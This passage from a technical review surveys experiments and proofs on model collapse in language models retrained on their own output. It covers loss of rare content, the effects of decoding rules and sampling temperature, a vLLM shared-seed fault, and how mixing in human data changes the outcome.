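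The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about 7 billion weights each, and ran ten generations of retraining, starting from 50,000 passages of the Pile, a large public collection of text. In each generation, the current model continued 50,000 prompts of 50 tokens, at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the results. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

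To study the tail, they counted 50 kinds of English sentence construction, sorted them into four groups by frequency, and used entropy to measure the variety in each group. After ten generations of retraining LLaMA-2-7B on its own text, the rarest group kept 32% of its original entropy and the most common group kept 88%. The resampling argument predicts this pattern, in which rare items are lost first.

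How long a construction survived also depended on its type. Constructions that depend on the surrounding conversation disappeared first, lasting until generation 4.2 on average. Examples are rhetorical questions and clefts, such as "It was Mary who left", which stresses one part of the sentence. Passives and comparatives lasted until generation 6.1, and basic structures such as subject, verb and object until 8.7. The correlation between a construction's survival time and the logarithm of its frequency was 0.73, so frequency accounts for about half of the variation in survival. Guo, Wu and Yiu think the rest is partly because language models handle the form of a sentence better than its use in context. The two explanations are hard to separate because rare constructions are often the context-dependent ones.

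A model can replace rare forms as well as lose them. The researchers tested 200 English verbs, half regular and half irregular, and the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% over the ten generations. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while common forms such as "went" lasted until the tenth. In German, regular forms rose from 48% to 70%, and in Turkish from 71% to 91%. The researchers tested only this feature in German and Turkish, so the results on sentence constructions apply to English alone. Sampling drift has no preferred direction, so it does not easily explain a steady move towards regular forms in three languages.

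A third measure, the exponent in Zipf's law, is harder to interpret. It describes how steeply word frequency falls with rank. For LLaMA-2-7B it dropped from 1.07 to 0.82, which the researchers treat as a sign that the distribution was narrowing. But a lower exponent by itself means that word frequencies are more even, which would normally indicate a heavier tail. The drop is evidence of narrowing only if the vocabulary also shrank.

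The researchers consider their finding on compositionality the most important. Compositionality is the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, two sentences about one person giving something to another match well if both are built the same way. The score for unfiltered output rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Human text scored 0.43. The models' accuracy on a separate test of interpreting new combinations of familiar parts also rose, from 34% to 39%, then fell to 21%.

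Iterated learning may explain the rise and fall. Passing language through a learner removes irregularities, which at first makes the language more orderly. Without pressure to communicate, the simplification continues until useful distinctions disappear too. If the rise came only from removing noise in web text, it shouldn't occur when the starting data is clean. The researchers tested this by starting again from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The fall is convincing, but a rise of 0.02 is weak support for the theory.

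Randomly discarding 30% of the output in each generation left the final score unchanged at 0.33. When another model scored the output on reading tasks and the researchers kept the best 70%, the score was 0.48 after ten generations. The peak came earlier with a lower temperature and with fewer passages per generation.

The study is unusual in sorting its results by rarity, but the rare items it measures are grammatical patterns. A model might lose rare patterns such as clefts and still remember rare facts, such as the names of small villages in Wales, or the reverse.

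### Facts and fluency

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested whether a model keeps its factual knowledge when it is repeatedly retrained on its own text. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model, and 8,000 64-token blocks of WikiText-2. In separate runs, synthetic text made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the training data. Each run lasted about 15 generations, with half an epoch of training per generation. They measured knowledge with MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, taking 100 questions from each of five subjects, including world religions and US history.

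They describe three stages. At first the model mostly keeps its knowledge. Then it gives confident wrong answers in the right format. Finally its output becomes incoherent and its accuracy approaches chance. The run with 25% synthetic data reached the second stage only in late generations, and the run with 50% reached it about halfway through. The run with 100% reached it early and went on to the third stage.

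One question asked what motivated the Spanish in the Americas. In the run with 25% synthetic data, the model at first gave the correct answer, expanding territories under Spanish control, with a probability of 0.999. By generation 6, it incorrectly answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.94. The style of the answer would not have seemed odd to a user.

The model stayed fluent only in runs that included real text. With 100% synthetic data, it was writing "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms" by generation 8, and by generation 15 its output was fragments and stray symbols. The range of words it used had fallen by about half. Between generations 5 and 10, its perplexity on its own text was stable while its perplexity on real text rose, so testing the model only on its own output would have missed the problem.

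Accuracy fell more slowly when the training text was related to the exam subject. With passages chosen for relevance to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points with general Wikipedia text.

The researchers report no control run on real text alone. Repeatedly fine-tuning a chat model on fragments of Wikipedia could make it worse at exam questions even if people had written every word, so the share of the decline due to synthetic data is unknown. The experiment measured knowledge, variety and average error, but the researchers didn't sort the questions by how rare the facts were, so it doesn't show whether the model forgot obscure facts before well-known ones.

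### Larger models and more text

In most of these experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on a few thousand or a few hundred thousand short texts. Two groups have come closer to how developers build large models by using continual pretraining, in which a pretrained model continues training on large amounts of general text.

In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues built collapsebench, which automates the cycle of generating, curating and training so that researchers can compare results. In their continual pretraining runs, accuracy dropped consistently over the generations when the share of synthetic data was high. Realistic curation of that data reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it. Because accuracy is an average over a test, these results don't show what happened to rare content.

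Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran three rounds on OLMo-2, a family of open models whose training data are public. They used models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. In each round, the current model generated a billion tokens, starting from nothing or from 3 or 64 tokens of real text, and then continued training on them. The researchers measured perplexity on the original pretraining text and average scores on six standard benchmarks:

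| Model | | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | Benchmark average | 59.9 | 58.4 to 59.0 |
| | Perplexity | 11.0 | 11.8 to 12.0 |
| 13 billion weights | Benchmark average | 65.3 | 63.1 to 63.6 |
| | Perplexity | 9.6 | 10.1 to 10.2 |

The ranges cover the three prompt lengths. One round of training on a billion tokens of real text from another corpus raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, so the generated text caused the decline, not the extra training. The losses are small but consistent, and much smaller than in the *Nature* experiment, where perplexity rose by more than half. Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse and consider it inherent to naive self-training. Three rounds are too few to show whether the decline would continue or level off.

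They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare generated passages with passages from the original corpus. When the smaller model wrote without a prompt, GPT-4o preferred the original text in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three. With 64 tokens of real text as a prompt, the preference grew only from 79% to 84%. The researchers also measured variety with embeddings, but found no consistent relationship between it and benchmark scores. They concluded that poor quality was a more likely cause of the decline than a lack of variety.

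The smaller model may have lost some knowledge in the run without prompts. Its score on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall on questions that people typed into Google, fell from 29.0 to 26.0, while its MMLU score barely moved, from 59.8 to 59.4. Natural Questions requires the model to produce an answer, while MMLU lets it choose from a list, so some facts may have become harder for the model to retrieve. The drop on Natural Questions was smaller in the other runs, and the researchers didn't separate common facts from rare ones.

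| Experiment | Model size (weights) | New text per generation | Generations | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briesch and colleagues | 10.6 million | 10,000 logic expressions | 50 | Correctness, variety |
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million | About 2 million words | 9 | Average error, probability of samples |
| Guo, Shang and colleagues | 350 million | 40,000 to 307,000 texts | 6 | Variety |
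| Keisha and colleagues | 1 billion | Up to 512,000 tokens | About 15 | Factual accuracy, variety, average error |
| Guo, Wu and Yiu | 7 billion | 50,000 passages | 10 | Rare constructions, variety |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 7 and 13 billion | 1 billion tokens | 3 | Average error, benchmark scores, variety |

Even a billion tokens is little compared with the training data for Llama 2, a 2023 model, which Guo, Shang and colleagues put at about 2 trillion tokens, 2,000 times as much. Nakamura and colleagues caution that their models are much smaller than closed ones such as GPT-5 and might behave differently. The direction of any difference isn't obvious. A larger sample reduces sampling drift and a larger model makes fewer learning errors, but neither would remove decoding bias.

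Only one experiment in the table, by Guo, Wu and Yiu, tracked rare items separately from common ones, and it used 50,000 passages per generation. The measurements available at a billion tokens per round are averages across rare and common items.

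## How much of the observed loss came from finite sampling?

Finite sampling probably caused only a small part of the loss measured in language models. In experiments that changed one cause at a time, decoding rules and training errors did more damage than the limited number of samples. However, most of these experiments measured average error or variety. Sampling drift mainly affects items that occur only a few times, so it barely changes these averages.

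The proofs and the language-model experiment in the *Nature* paper involve different causes of loss. Shumailov and colleagues name three errors, but their proof for a list of items assumes a perfect fit, so only the error from finite samples remains. Their theorem for the bell curve also allows for original data that are not bell-shaped, which the model can be too simple to fit (expressivity error). They note that expressivity error on its own can occur only in the first generation, because after that the data have a shape the model can fit.

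In the experiment, errors from the model and its training could combine with the effects of beam search. Beam search uses no randomness, so there was no sampling drift in the strict sense, although the set of prompts was finite. *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes that text from decoding rules of this kind would over-represent the most common patterns even if the model matched its data perfectly. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search.

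### Temperature 0.9 against a million samples

Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Doing this to a bell curve gives another bell curve with T times the variance. At a temperature of 0.9, each generation keeps 90% of the variance, so 35% is left after ten generations. The share of values more than three original standard deviations from the mean falls from 0.27% to about 0.00004%.

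None of these figures depends on the sample size. With a million samples per generation and no decoding rule, drift lowers the typical variance by only about 0.001% over the same ten generations, and chance moves the variance of any single run up or down by about 0.4%. Drift would shrink the typical variance as fast as a temperature of 0.9 does if each generation had only about ten samples.

Generating a billion samples instead of a million makes the loss from drift a thousand times smaller but doesn't change the loss from temperature.

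### What the rules remove from a list

For a list of items with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the new probability of item i is

pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

If each refit is exact, sampling for t generations at temperature T gives the same result as sampling the first model once at temperature T^t. Ten generations at 0.9 are equivalent to one generation at 0.35, as are about three generations at 0.7. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) describes the end point, where each item is always followed by the same next item.

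The toy surname table changes as follows:

| Surname | Original probability | After 1 generation at 0.9 | After 10 generations at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 62% | 64.8% | 88.8% |
| Jones | 30% | 28.9% | 11.1% |
| Pettigrew | 6% | 4.8% | 0.11% |
| Quennell | 2% | 1.4% | 0.005% |

Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes Quennell from this table in the first round and then stops, because Smith and Jones together still hold less than 95% and the rule has to keep Pettigrew to reach it. On a long list, it keeps removing words in later rounds. Suppose the program draws words from a single list of a million that follows Zipf's law exactly. The first round keeps the 487,000 most common words and removes the rest, which made up 5% of the text. After ten rounds, only about 3,100 words are left, and these made up 60% of the original text. By comparison, drift in a sample of 100 million words removes only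 about a hundred words at the first refit.

This exaggerates the effect on a real language model, whose distribution over the next word depends on the context. Top-p may exclude "Quennell" after "Mr" but keep it in an article about the Quennell family.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured how much top-p sampling removes from a real model. They retrained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions, sampled with top-p at 0.95. At first, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of the steps, so top-p removed every other token there. Overall, the sampler kept 81% of the model's entropy. After five rounds the model had become more confident, so the same top-p setting left only one token at 90% of the steps and kept 64% of the entropy.

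Developers use settings like these to make training data. The synthetic texts in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) came from a model with 7 billion weights, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. In the surname table, applying that temperature and then that top-p removes both Pettigrew and Quennell in a single round.

### Experiments that changed only the decoding rule

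Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran a loop similar to the *Nature* experiment's under six decoding rules. They used GPT-2 (117 million weights) and the newer SmolLM2 (360 million). In each of nine generations, the current model continued passages of WikiText-2, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations. The amount of text was the same under every rule. Human text scored 88.8 on variety, a measure of how little a text repeats itself.

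| Decoding rule | GPT-2: perplexity | GPT-2: variety | SmolLM2: perplexity | SmolLM2: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 29.3 | | 13.4 | |
| Most likely token every time | 82.7 | 0.7 | 90.2 | 3.0 |
| Five-way beam search | 78.1 | 10.9 | 88.9 | 2.9 |
| Model's own probabilities | 58.6 | 99.8 | 14.8 | 91.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 48.4 | 70.2 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
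| Top-p at 0.95 | 49.0 | 86.7 | 21.8 | 47.4 |

For SmolLM2, beam search raised perplexity by 75.5 points, while sampling from the model's own probabilities raised it by 1.4, about 2% as much. That smaller rise combines the effects of sampling drift, the model's limits and training errors. Even a mild temperature of 0.9 cut variety from 83 to 24.

With GPT-2, however, perplexity rose more without a decoding rule than with temperature, top-k or top-p. Without a rule, its text also became more varied than human writing, and its similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 on a scale where human text scores 100. A weak model gives some probability to many bad continuations, and sampling directly from the model puts some of them in the next training set. Decoding rules remove much of this nonsense along with the genuine tail. Drayson and colleagues concluded that truncated sampling leads to repetitive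 text, while direct sampling can lead to wordy, incoherent text.

Two other groups varied the sampling temperature. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, with 9 million weights, on children's stories and replaced the training data in each round. Over ten rounds, test loss rose from 1.82 to 2.91 at a temperature of 1.0 and to 9.85 at 0.3. Perplexity therefore rose from 6 to 18 at the higher temperature and to about 19,000 at the lower one.

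Benati and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on three novels and added each generation's samples to the earlier data. Validation loss rose by about 0.0001 per generation at a temperature of 1.0 and by 0.0087 at 0.7, about 90 times faster. To counteract the sharpening from low-temperature sampling, they added a training term that also teaches the model from samples it draws at a raised temperature, and the LSTM's loss stopped rising. In a similar loop with GPT-2, sampled at 0.8, the extra term only halved the damage, and perplexity still reached about 980 after 15 generations.

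### Errors in training

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the size of the model. If drift had caused the rise in loss at a temperature of 1.0, using a fifth of the data should have made the rise roughly five times as large. Over ten rounds, the rise was 1.16 with a fifth of the data and 1.09 with all of it. In a separate run, they enlarged the synthetic training set each round, which reduced the rise after four rounds from 0.58 to 0.36. But more data also gives the model more training steps, so the improvement could come from better fitting as well as less drift.

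Making the model about ten times larger reduced the rise after four rounds by only about a fifth. The rise was 0.66, 0.62 and 0.53 for Llama-2 models with 12, 42 and 126 million weights, respectively.

Training on one's own output does not have to narrow a model. Sumit and colleagues show this with a short calculation. Training moves the weights in the direction that makes a sampled answer y more probable, which is the gradient of log p(y). Averaged over exact samples from the model, the movement is

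Σ p(y) × ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇(Σ p(y)) = ∇1 = 0

Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the pushes in different directions cancel on average. Any particular finite sample still pushes the model somewhere, which is drift, but there is no steady pull towards narrower output. If the model does narrow steadily, something in the training loop must differ from this idealized case.

The original loop used top-p sampling and trained on each answer twice. The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds, with 79.5% kept per round. Turning off top-p raised this to 85.6%, and training on each answer once raised it to 94.4%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last, although this version used only one random seed. A control run on half the answers, each used twice, took as many training steps as the single-pass run but kept only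 88.1%, so fewer training steps don't fully explain the benefit of the single pass.

Training repeatedly on the same data causes an error that depends on finite sampling. The loop had one sampled answer per question, and training on it twice pulls the model towards that answer instead of towards its own full range of answers. With top-p off, the model kept 85.6% of its entropy per round with one answer per question, 90.2% with two and 91.9% with four. In the standard loop, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, so the model had narrowed without losing much measurable knowledge. The test did not separate rare facts from common ones.

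### When every request gets the same random numbers

One cause of the loss is a detail of the software that generates the text. Liu and Han studied vLLM, a popular program for running language models on many requests at once. For each token in the vocabulary, vLLM draws a random number q from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. It then picks the token with the largest p/q, where p is the token's probability.

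Suppose the draws (q) for the surname table are 1.5 for Smith, 0.9 for Jones, 0.03 for Pettigrew and 1.1 for Quennell. Dividing each name's probability (p) by its draw gives 0.41, 0.33, 2.0 and 0.02, so the program picks Pettigrew, which has the largest ratio. Over many independent draws, each name wins in proportion to its probability, because q/p follows an exponential distribution with rate p, and a name's chance of having the smallest q/p is proportional to that rate.

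The trouble starts when requests share their draws. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If a user passes one seed for a whole batch, vLLM gives each request its own generator started from that seed. Every request then gets the same draws at the same position in its text. A token with probability p that receives the draw x wins with probability

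e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

Pettigrew, with a probability of 6% and a draw of 0.03, has a 63% chance of being chosen. Any request that gives Pettigrew a moderate probability at that position is likely to produce it, whatever the prompt. Each text is still a valid sample on its own, so the problem is visible only when texts are compared across a batch. In 800 texts from StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, the word "in" appeared at one position 262 times, when about 5 would be normal.

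In a recursive loop, fine-tuning makes the selected tokens more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, those tokens get the same favorable draws and are selected by a larger margin. Liu and Han compare this to soldiers marching in step across a bridge, each step adding to the swing.

They tested the idea on eight models with 1 to 4 billion weights. In each generation a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs at a temperature of 1.0 with top-p at 0.95. A filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. To measure variety, they calculated the share of four-word sequences that were distinct. Two of the models, StableLM-2-1.6B and StableLM-3B, went through the loop under four seed rules. Both started at about 0.98 when all requests shared a seed and at 0.999 when each had its own. By the third generation they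 had reached these values:

| Seed rule | How it works | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | One seed for the whole batch, the same in every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Fresh | One seed for the whole batch, changed each generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Fixed per request | A different seed for each request, the same in every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Independent | A different seed for each request, changed each generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

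The fast collapse requires both sharing and reuse. With a replayed seed, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of StableLM-2-1.6B's 800 measured texts at the start, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. Seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by the third generation with a replayed seed. The same seven stayed at 0.98 or above with independent seeds.

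The damage also affects the model's weights. Liu and Han gave each request its own seed but kept the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model. Its variety recovered to 0.82, but 46% of the texts still contained the phrase that had filled every sample. Changing the shared seed each generation delays the problem but doesn't remove it. In one longer run with Minitron-4B, the most common phrase rose from 7% of the texts in the seventh generation to 30% in the eighth.

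Three of the eight models became incoherent even with independent seeds. Granite-3.3-2B began producing word salad in the second generation, and by the third, 93% of its texts contained long runs of symbols. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B degraded more slowly, into lists of words and switches of language, and the perplexity of their texts under a separate model rose to 2.6 and 3.5 times its starting value. The other five models drifted slowly, with perplexity rising by a third in the least affected and roughly doubling in the most affected. The four-word measure did not detect the incoherence because every piece of nonsense was different. Liu and Han did not test whether the incoherence depended on their prompts or training settings.

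At a temperature of 0.7, replaying the seed made almost no difference over six generations in the two StableLM models, probably because a lower temperature leaves fewer moderately probable tokens for a lucky draw to select. But with independent seeds, StableLM-2-1.6B's variety still fell from 0.991 to 0.945 in five generations at this temperature, while at 1.0 it stayed at 0.999. Both runs used the same sample size, so the difference comes from decoding bias.

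### Which earlier results this affects

*Collapse or Thrive*, one of the studies suggesting that developers can contain the damage, has duplicates of the kind this fault produces. The study included runs with Google's Gemma-2-27B, and its sampling script sent vLLM 64 identical empty prompts at a time, requesting 64 texts from each and passing one seed. Liu and Han ran the same call with a smaller model and got 64 different texts, each copied 64 times, instead of 4,096 different ones.

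They then checked the project's released data for repeated texts. In one file from the second round, only 907 of 12,531 texts were distinct, and 167 texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times made up three quarters of the file. The next round of training used these copies. We can't tell from the count how many of them the model would have produced anyway, or how much they affected the study's results.

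The seed fault could not have affected all the earlier reports of collapse:

| Experiment | Decoding | Could a replayed seed explain the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Beam search | No, beam search uses no random draws |
| Briesch and colleagues | Temperature 0.8 | Unlikely, they used nanoGPT, a separate codebase |
| Guo, Shang and colleagues, stories | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | Unlikely, replay had almost no effect at 0.7 |
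| Guo, Wu and Yiu | Temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95 | Unclear, Liu and Han did not test 0.8 |
| *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* | Mostly temperature 1.0, with vLLM | Possibly, the paper does not state its seed settings |
| *Collapse or Thrive*, Gemma-2-27B | Temperature 1.0, with vLLM | Partly, its released data contain the copies |

The fault does not affect text generated with Hugging Face's standard software, which draws random numbers separately for each request in a batch. Nobody has rerun the earlier experiments with independent seeds, so the table shows only where the fault might matter.

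A sampling temperature of 0.8 could explain the most dramatic early result, from Briesch and colleagues, whose loop reached a single logic expression hundreds of times sooner than drift alone would have. If the refits were exact, ten generations at 0.8 would equal one round at about 0.11, which would turn a 60% to 40% choice between two tokens into 98% to 2%. By generation 15, when about 400 distinct expressions remained, the equivalent temperature would be 0.035. This sharpening also favours whichever option is already ahead, which fits how their loop amplified the majority kind of expression. When the data began evenly split, chance decided which kind got ahead.

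## Does keeping human data in the mix stop the loss?

Including human data in every generation prevents complete collapse, but how much of the tail survives depends on how many human samples each generation contains and whether they are new. Researchers have proved guarantees for several ways of mixing human and synthetic data, but nearly all concern average error, so a model could satisfy them and still lose rare content. For a simple list of items, we can calculate directly how mixing affects a rare one.

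### A fresh share in every generation

Suppose each generation's training set contains M surnames. Each name comes from the original distribution with probability g, and from the current model with probability 1 − g. If a name's true probability is q and its probability in the current model is p, its expected frequency in the next training set is

g × q + (1 − g) × p

On average, each generation closes a fraction g of the gap between p and q, so the expected frequency returns to q from any starting point, even zero.

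The actual frequency still fluctuates. Drawing M names adds a variance of about q(1 − q)/M in each generation, while the fresh data multiply the existing error by 1 − g and its variance by (1 − g)². The variance V settles where the two effects balance:

V = (1 − g)² × V + q(1 − q)/M

which gives

V = q(1 − q) / (M × (1 − (1 − g)²))

This is an approximation that works well when each generation contains many human samples.

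If a name should appear ten times per generation and g is 10%, the variance of its count is 10/(1 − 0.9²), or about 53. The standard deviation is about 7.3 copies, or 73% of the expected count. The count is often only a few copies or nearly twenty, and the name is missing from about 1.8% of generations. After an absence, the next training set contains one copy from the fresh data on average, so the name has a 63% chance of returning immediately. In a replacement loop, the same name would have an 82% chance of being permanently lost after 100 generations.

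| Fresh human share | Typical spread around 10 copies | Generations with no copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 copies | about 44% |
| 10% | 7.3 copies | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3.7 copies | 0.02% |
| 100% | 3.2 copies | 0.005% |

When g is small, 1 − (1 − g)² is close to 2g, so the model is about as accurate as one fitted once to 2gM human samples. Since gM is the number of human samples in each generation, accuracy depends on that number and hardly at all on their share of the training set. Keeping the typical error for a one-in-a-million name to 50% takes about two million fresh human names per generation, whether they make up 10% of the training set or 0.1%.

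### A fixed stock and a growing pool

A developer might instead reuse the same human data in every generation. Suppose this fixed stock makes up 10% of every training set and new samples from the latest model make up the rest. The name that should appear ten times per generation would then appear in the stock once on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing there at all. If the stock doesn't contain it, its expected count falls by 10% per generation until the name disappears permanently.

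If the stock does contain the name, it can never disappear from the training data. But the loop pulls the name's frequency towards its frequency in the stock, not its true frequency. If a name should have appeared once in the stock but happened to appear twice, it will stay about twice as common as it should be. Names that came into use after the developer collected the stock never enter the loop.

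In an accumulation loop where each generation adds M synthetic samples, only 1% of the pool is human by the hundredth generation. The drift still dies out, because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool and its random error contributes only 1/i² as much variance as the first batch's. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the variance after the first batch, the same factor as in the linear-regression result.

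A larger training set alone does not stop the loss. If a developer discards the old data and generates an entirely synthetic set as large as the accumulated pool, the sample size grows only in proportion to the number of generations, so the error still grows without limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* credits this observation to Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe.

The table compares the regimes for the same name after 100 generations, assuming exact refits and no decoding rule. Every model trains on M samples, except in the accumulation loop that uses the whole pool, where the training set has grown to 100 times that size.

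| Training data | Typical error in the name's frequency | Chance that the name is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, no human data | 316% | 82% |
| 10% fixed human stock | 121% | 37% |
| 10% fresh human data | 73% | 1.8% |
| Accumulation, random M samples from the pool | 55% | under 1% |
| Accumulation, whole pool | 40% | under 0.01% |
| Human data only | 32% | under 0.01% |

### Human data and decoding bias

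Accumulation does less well once the sampler itself disfavours the name. Suppose a decoding rule reduces a rare name's probability to a fraction b of what the model gives it. With a fresh share g, its frequency settles at

q × g / (1 − (1 − g) × b)

Under accumulation, every new batch contains the name less often than the pool does, so the name's frequency in the pool keeps falling, roughly in proportion to n^(−(1 − b)) after n generations.

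| Share of the name's probability that decoding keeps | Frequency with 10% fresh data | Frequency after 100 generations of accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% of the true value | 66%, still falling |
| 50% | 18% | 11%, still falling |
| None | 10% | 1%, still falling |

If model output replaces all the human data and the decoding rule keeps 90% of the name's probability in each generation, the name's frequency after 100 generations would be 0.003% of its true value. Both ways of keeping human data do much better, but even under this mild rule, adding fresh human data leaves the name at about half its true frequency.

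These calculations assume that the rule cuts the name by the same proportion every time, whatever the context.

### Experiments and proofs for each regime

Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops for image generators. One used only synthetic images, one kept a fixed set of real images and added synthetic ones, and one added new real images in every generation. According to the summary in *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025), collapse was slow or did not happen when the loop included real data, depending on how much real data each generation received.

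Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied repeated training on a fixed set of real data combined with new samples from the latest model. They proved that this loop can be stable, meaning that small errors don't grow, if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. Barzilai and Shamir point out that most of the training data must be real in every generation. Xie and Hu add that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, and that a weak first model or a very small real share can lead to drift or collapse. Even a stable loop doesn't bring back anything the first model failed to learn, such as a particular rare fact.

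Seddik and colleagues also estimated how much synthetic data a mixed loop can include without collapsing. In their simulations, training each model on samples from several recent models, instead of only the latest, delayed total collapse but didn't prevent it. When each model trained on a random mixture that included the real data, successive models got worse, but the decline soon levelled off.

The best-known evidence for accumulation comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch in every generation, on 470 million tokens of children's stories. Test loss rose under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation, for every architecture and temperature tested. The accumulating models also trained for more steps because their data kept growing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories at a kindergarten reading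 level, so the original data had little tail to lose.

The group found the same contrast in a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, where test loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation. In an image model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces, test error rose even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces generated with accumulation still varied in major features such as gender, but the model apparently stopped generating details such as glasses and accessories. This is one of the few published hints about how accumulation affects less common content. The researchers also mention work by Martínez and colleagues, in which a different image model trained on a much smaller dataset deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

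Accumulation makes training sets grow without limit, which costs money. *Collapse or Thrive* therefore tested a version in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each model trains on a subset of fixed size. Test loss rose slowly, whereas it rose quickly under replacement and stayed stable under full accumulation. The study found this ordering for bell curves, kernel density estimation (a smoothing method) and fine-tuned language models.

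Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the linear-regression result to exponential families, which are probability distributions, such as the bell curve and the Poisson distribution, that can be fitted using only a few averages of the data. They showed that accumulation multiplies the original error by at most π²/6. Their proof fixes the number of generations and lets the sample size grow without limit, so it doesn't cover the case where the sample size is fixed and the human share keeps shrinking.

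A developer who can tell human data from synthetic data can also weight them differently. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) proposes a framework of this kind. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n new human samples and n samples from the previous model. With equal weights, the long-run variance of the estimate is 0.667 times that of an estimate from n human samples alone. The best weight on the human half is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and it reduces the factor to 0.618 also. Both mixtures do better than the n new human samples alone because the previous model carries information from earlier human data. Using the best weight instead of equal weights reduces the variance by only about 7%.

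### Accumulation needs a well-behaved model

Barzilai and Shamir addressed the question that Dey and Donoho left open. In their setting, the loop starts with n human samples, each generation adds n samples from the latest model, and the next model is the one that makes the whole pool most probable. They proved that, with high probability, the model stays within about 1/√n of the truth, however small the human share becomes, as long as n grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

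The proof requires that small changes to the model's parameters cause only small, smooth changes in its probabilities, that every possible output always have a probability above zero, and that the data contain enough information to determine every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. The last condition is the doubtful one, since a large network can usually produce the same output with many different weights.

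They then showed that accumulation can fail badly without such conditions. In one of their constructions, the true data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the largest value in the data falls slightly short of 1, the best fit in the model family moves a tiny amount of probability to values between 2 and 3. This first model is still very accurate, but by a rough calculation, there is about a one in five chance that at least one of its n samples lands between 2 and 3. The family can also put a very narrow spike of probability on such a false point. The spike raises the probability of the whole pool so much that the next fit moves far from the truth, even though the n real samples are still in the pool.

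In a second construction, the number of generations before collapse can grow as slowly as one likes with n, for example as log log n. Both examples are artificial and depend on tiny parameter changes having enormous effects, which Barzilai and Shamir think any such counterexample would need. The examples still show that keeping the original data is not always enough.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, found another condition that applies to pipelines that discard part of the data before fitting. They studied statistical problems in which a program ranks thousands of variables and keeps only those that seem relevant. One dataset had 71 observations, each with 4,088 gene-expression measurements. When each generation's model supplied the labels for the next, the program's choices drifted from those it made with real labels, and no later fit could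 recover a discarded gene.

Keeping a fixed fraction of real labels preserved part of the original signal, but the sample never grew, so weak signals stayed hard to detect. Accumulating labels could do better, but only if the relevant variables still ranked above the others in the pooled labels. If the ranking had reversed, more data only made the program more likely to make the wrong choice.

### Why more data can stop helping

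Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached much more pessimistic conclusions by asking whether adding data still improves a model when part of the data is synthetic, rather than whether the error eventually grows without limit.

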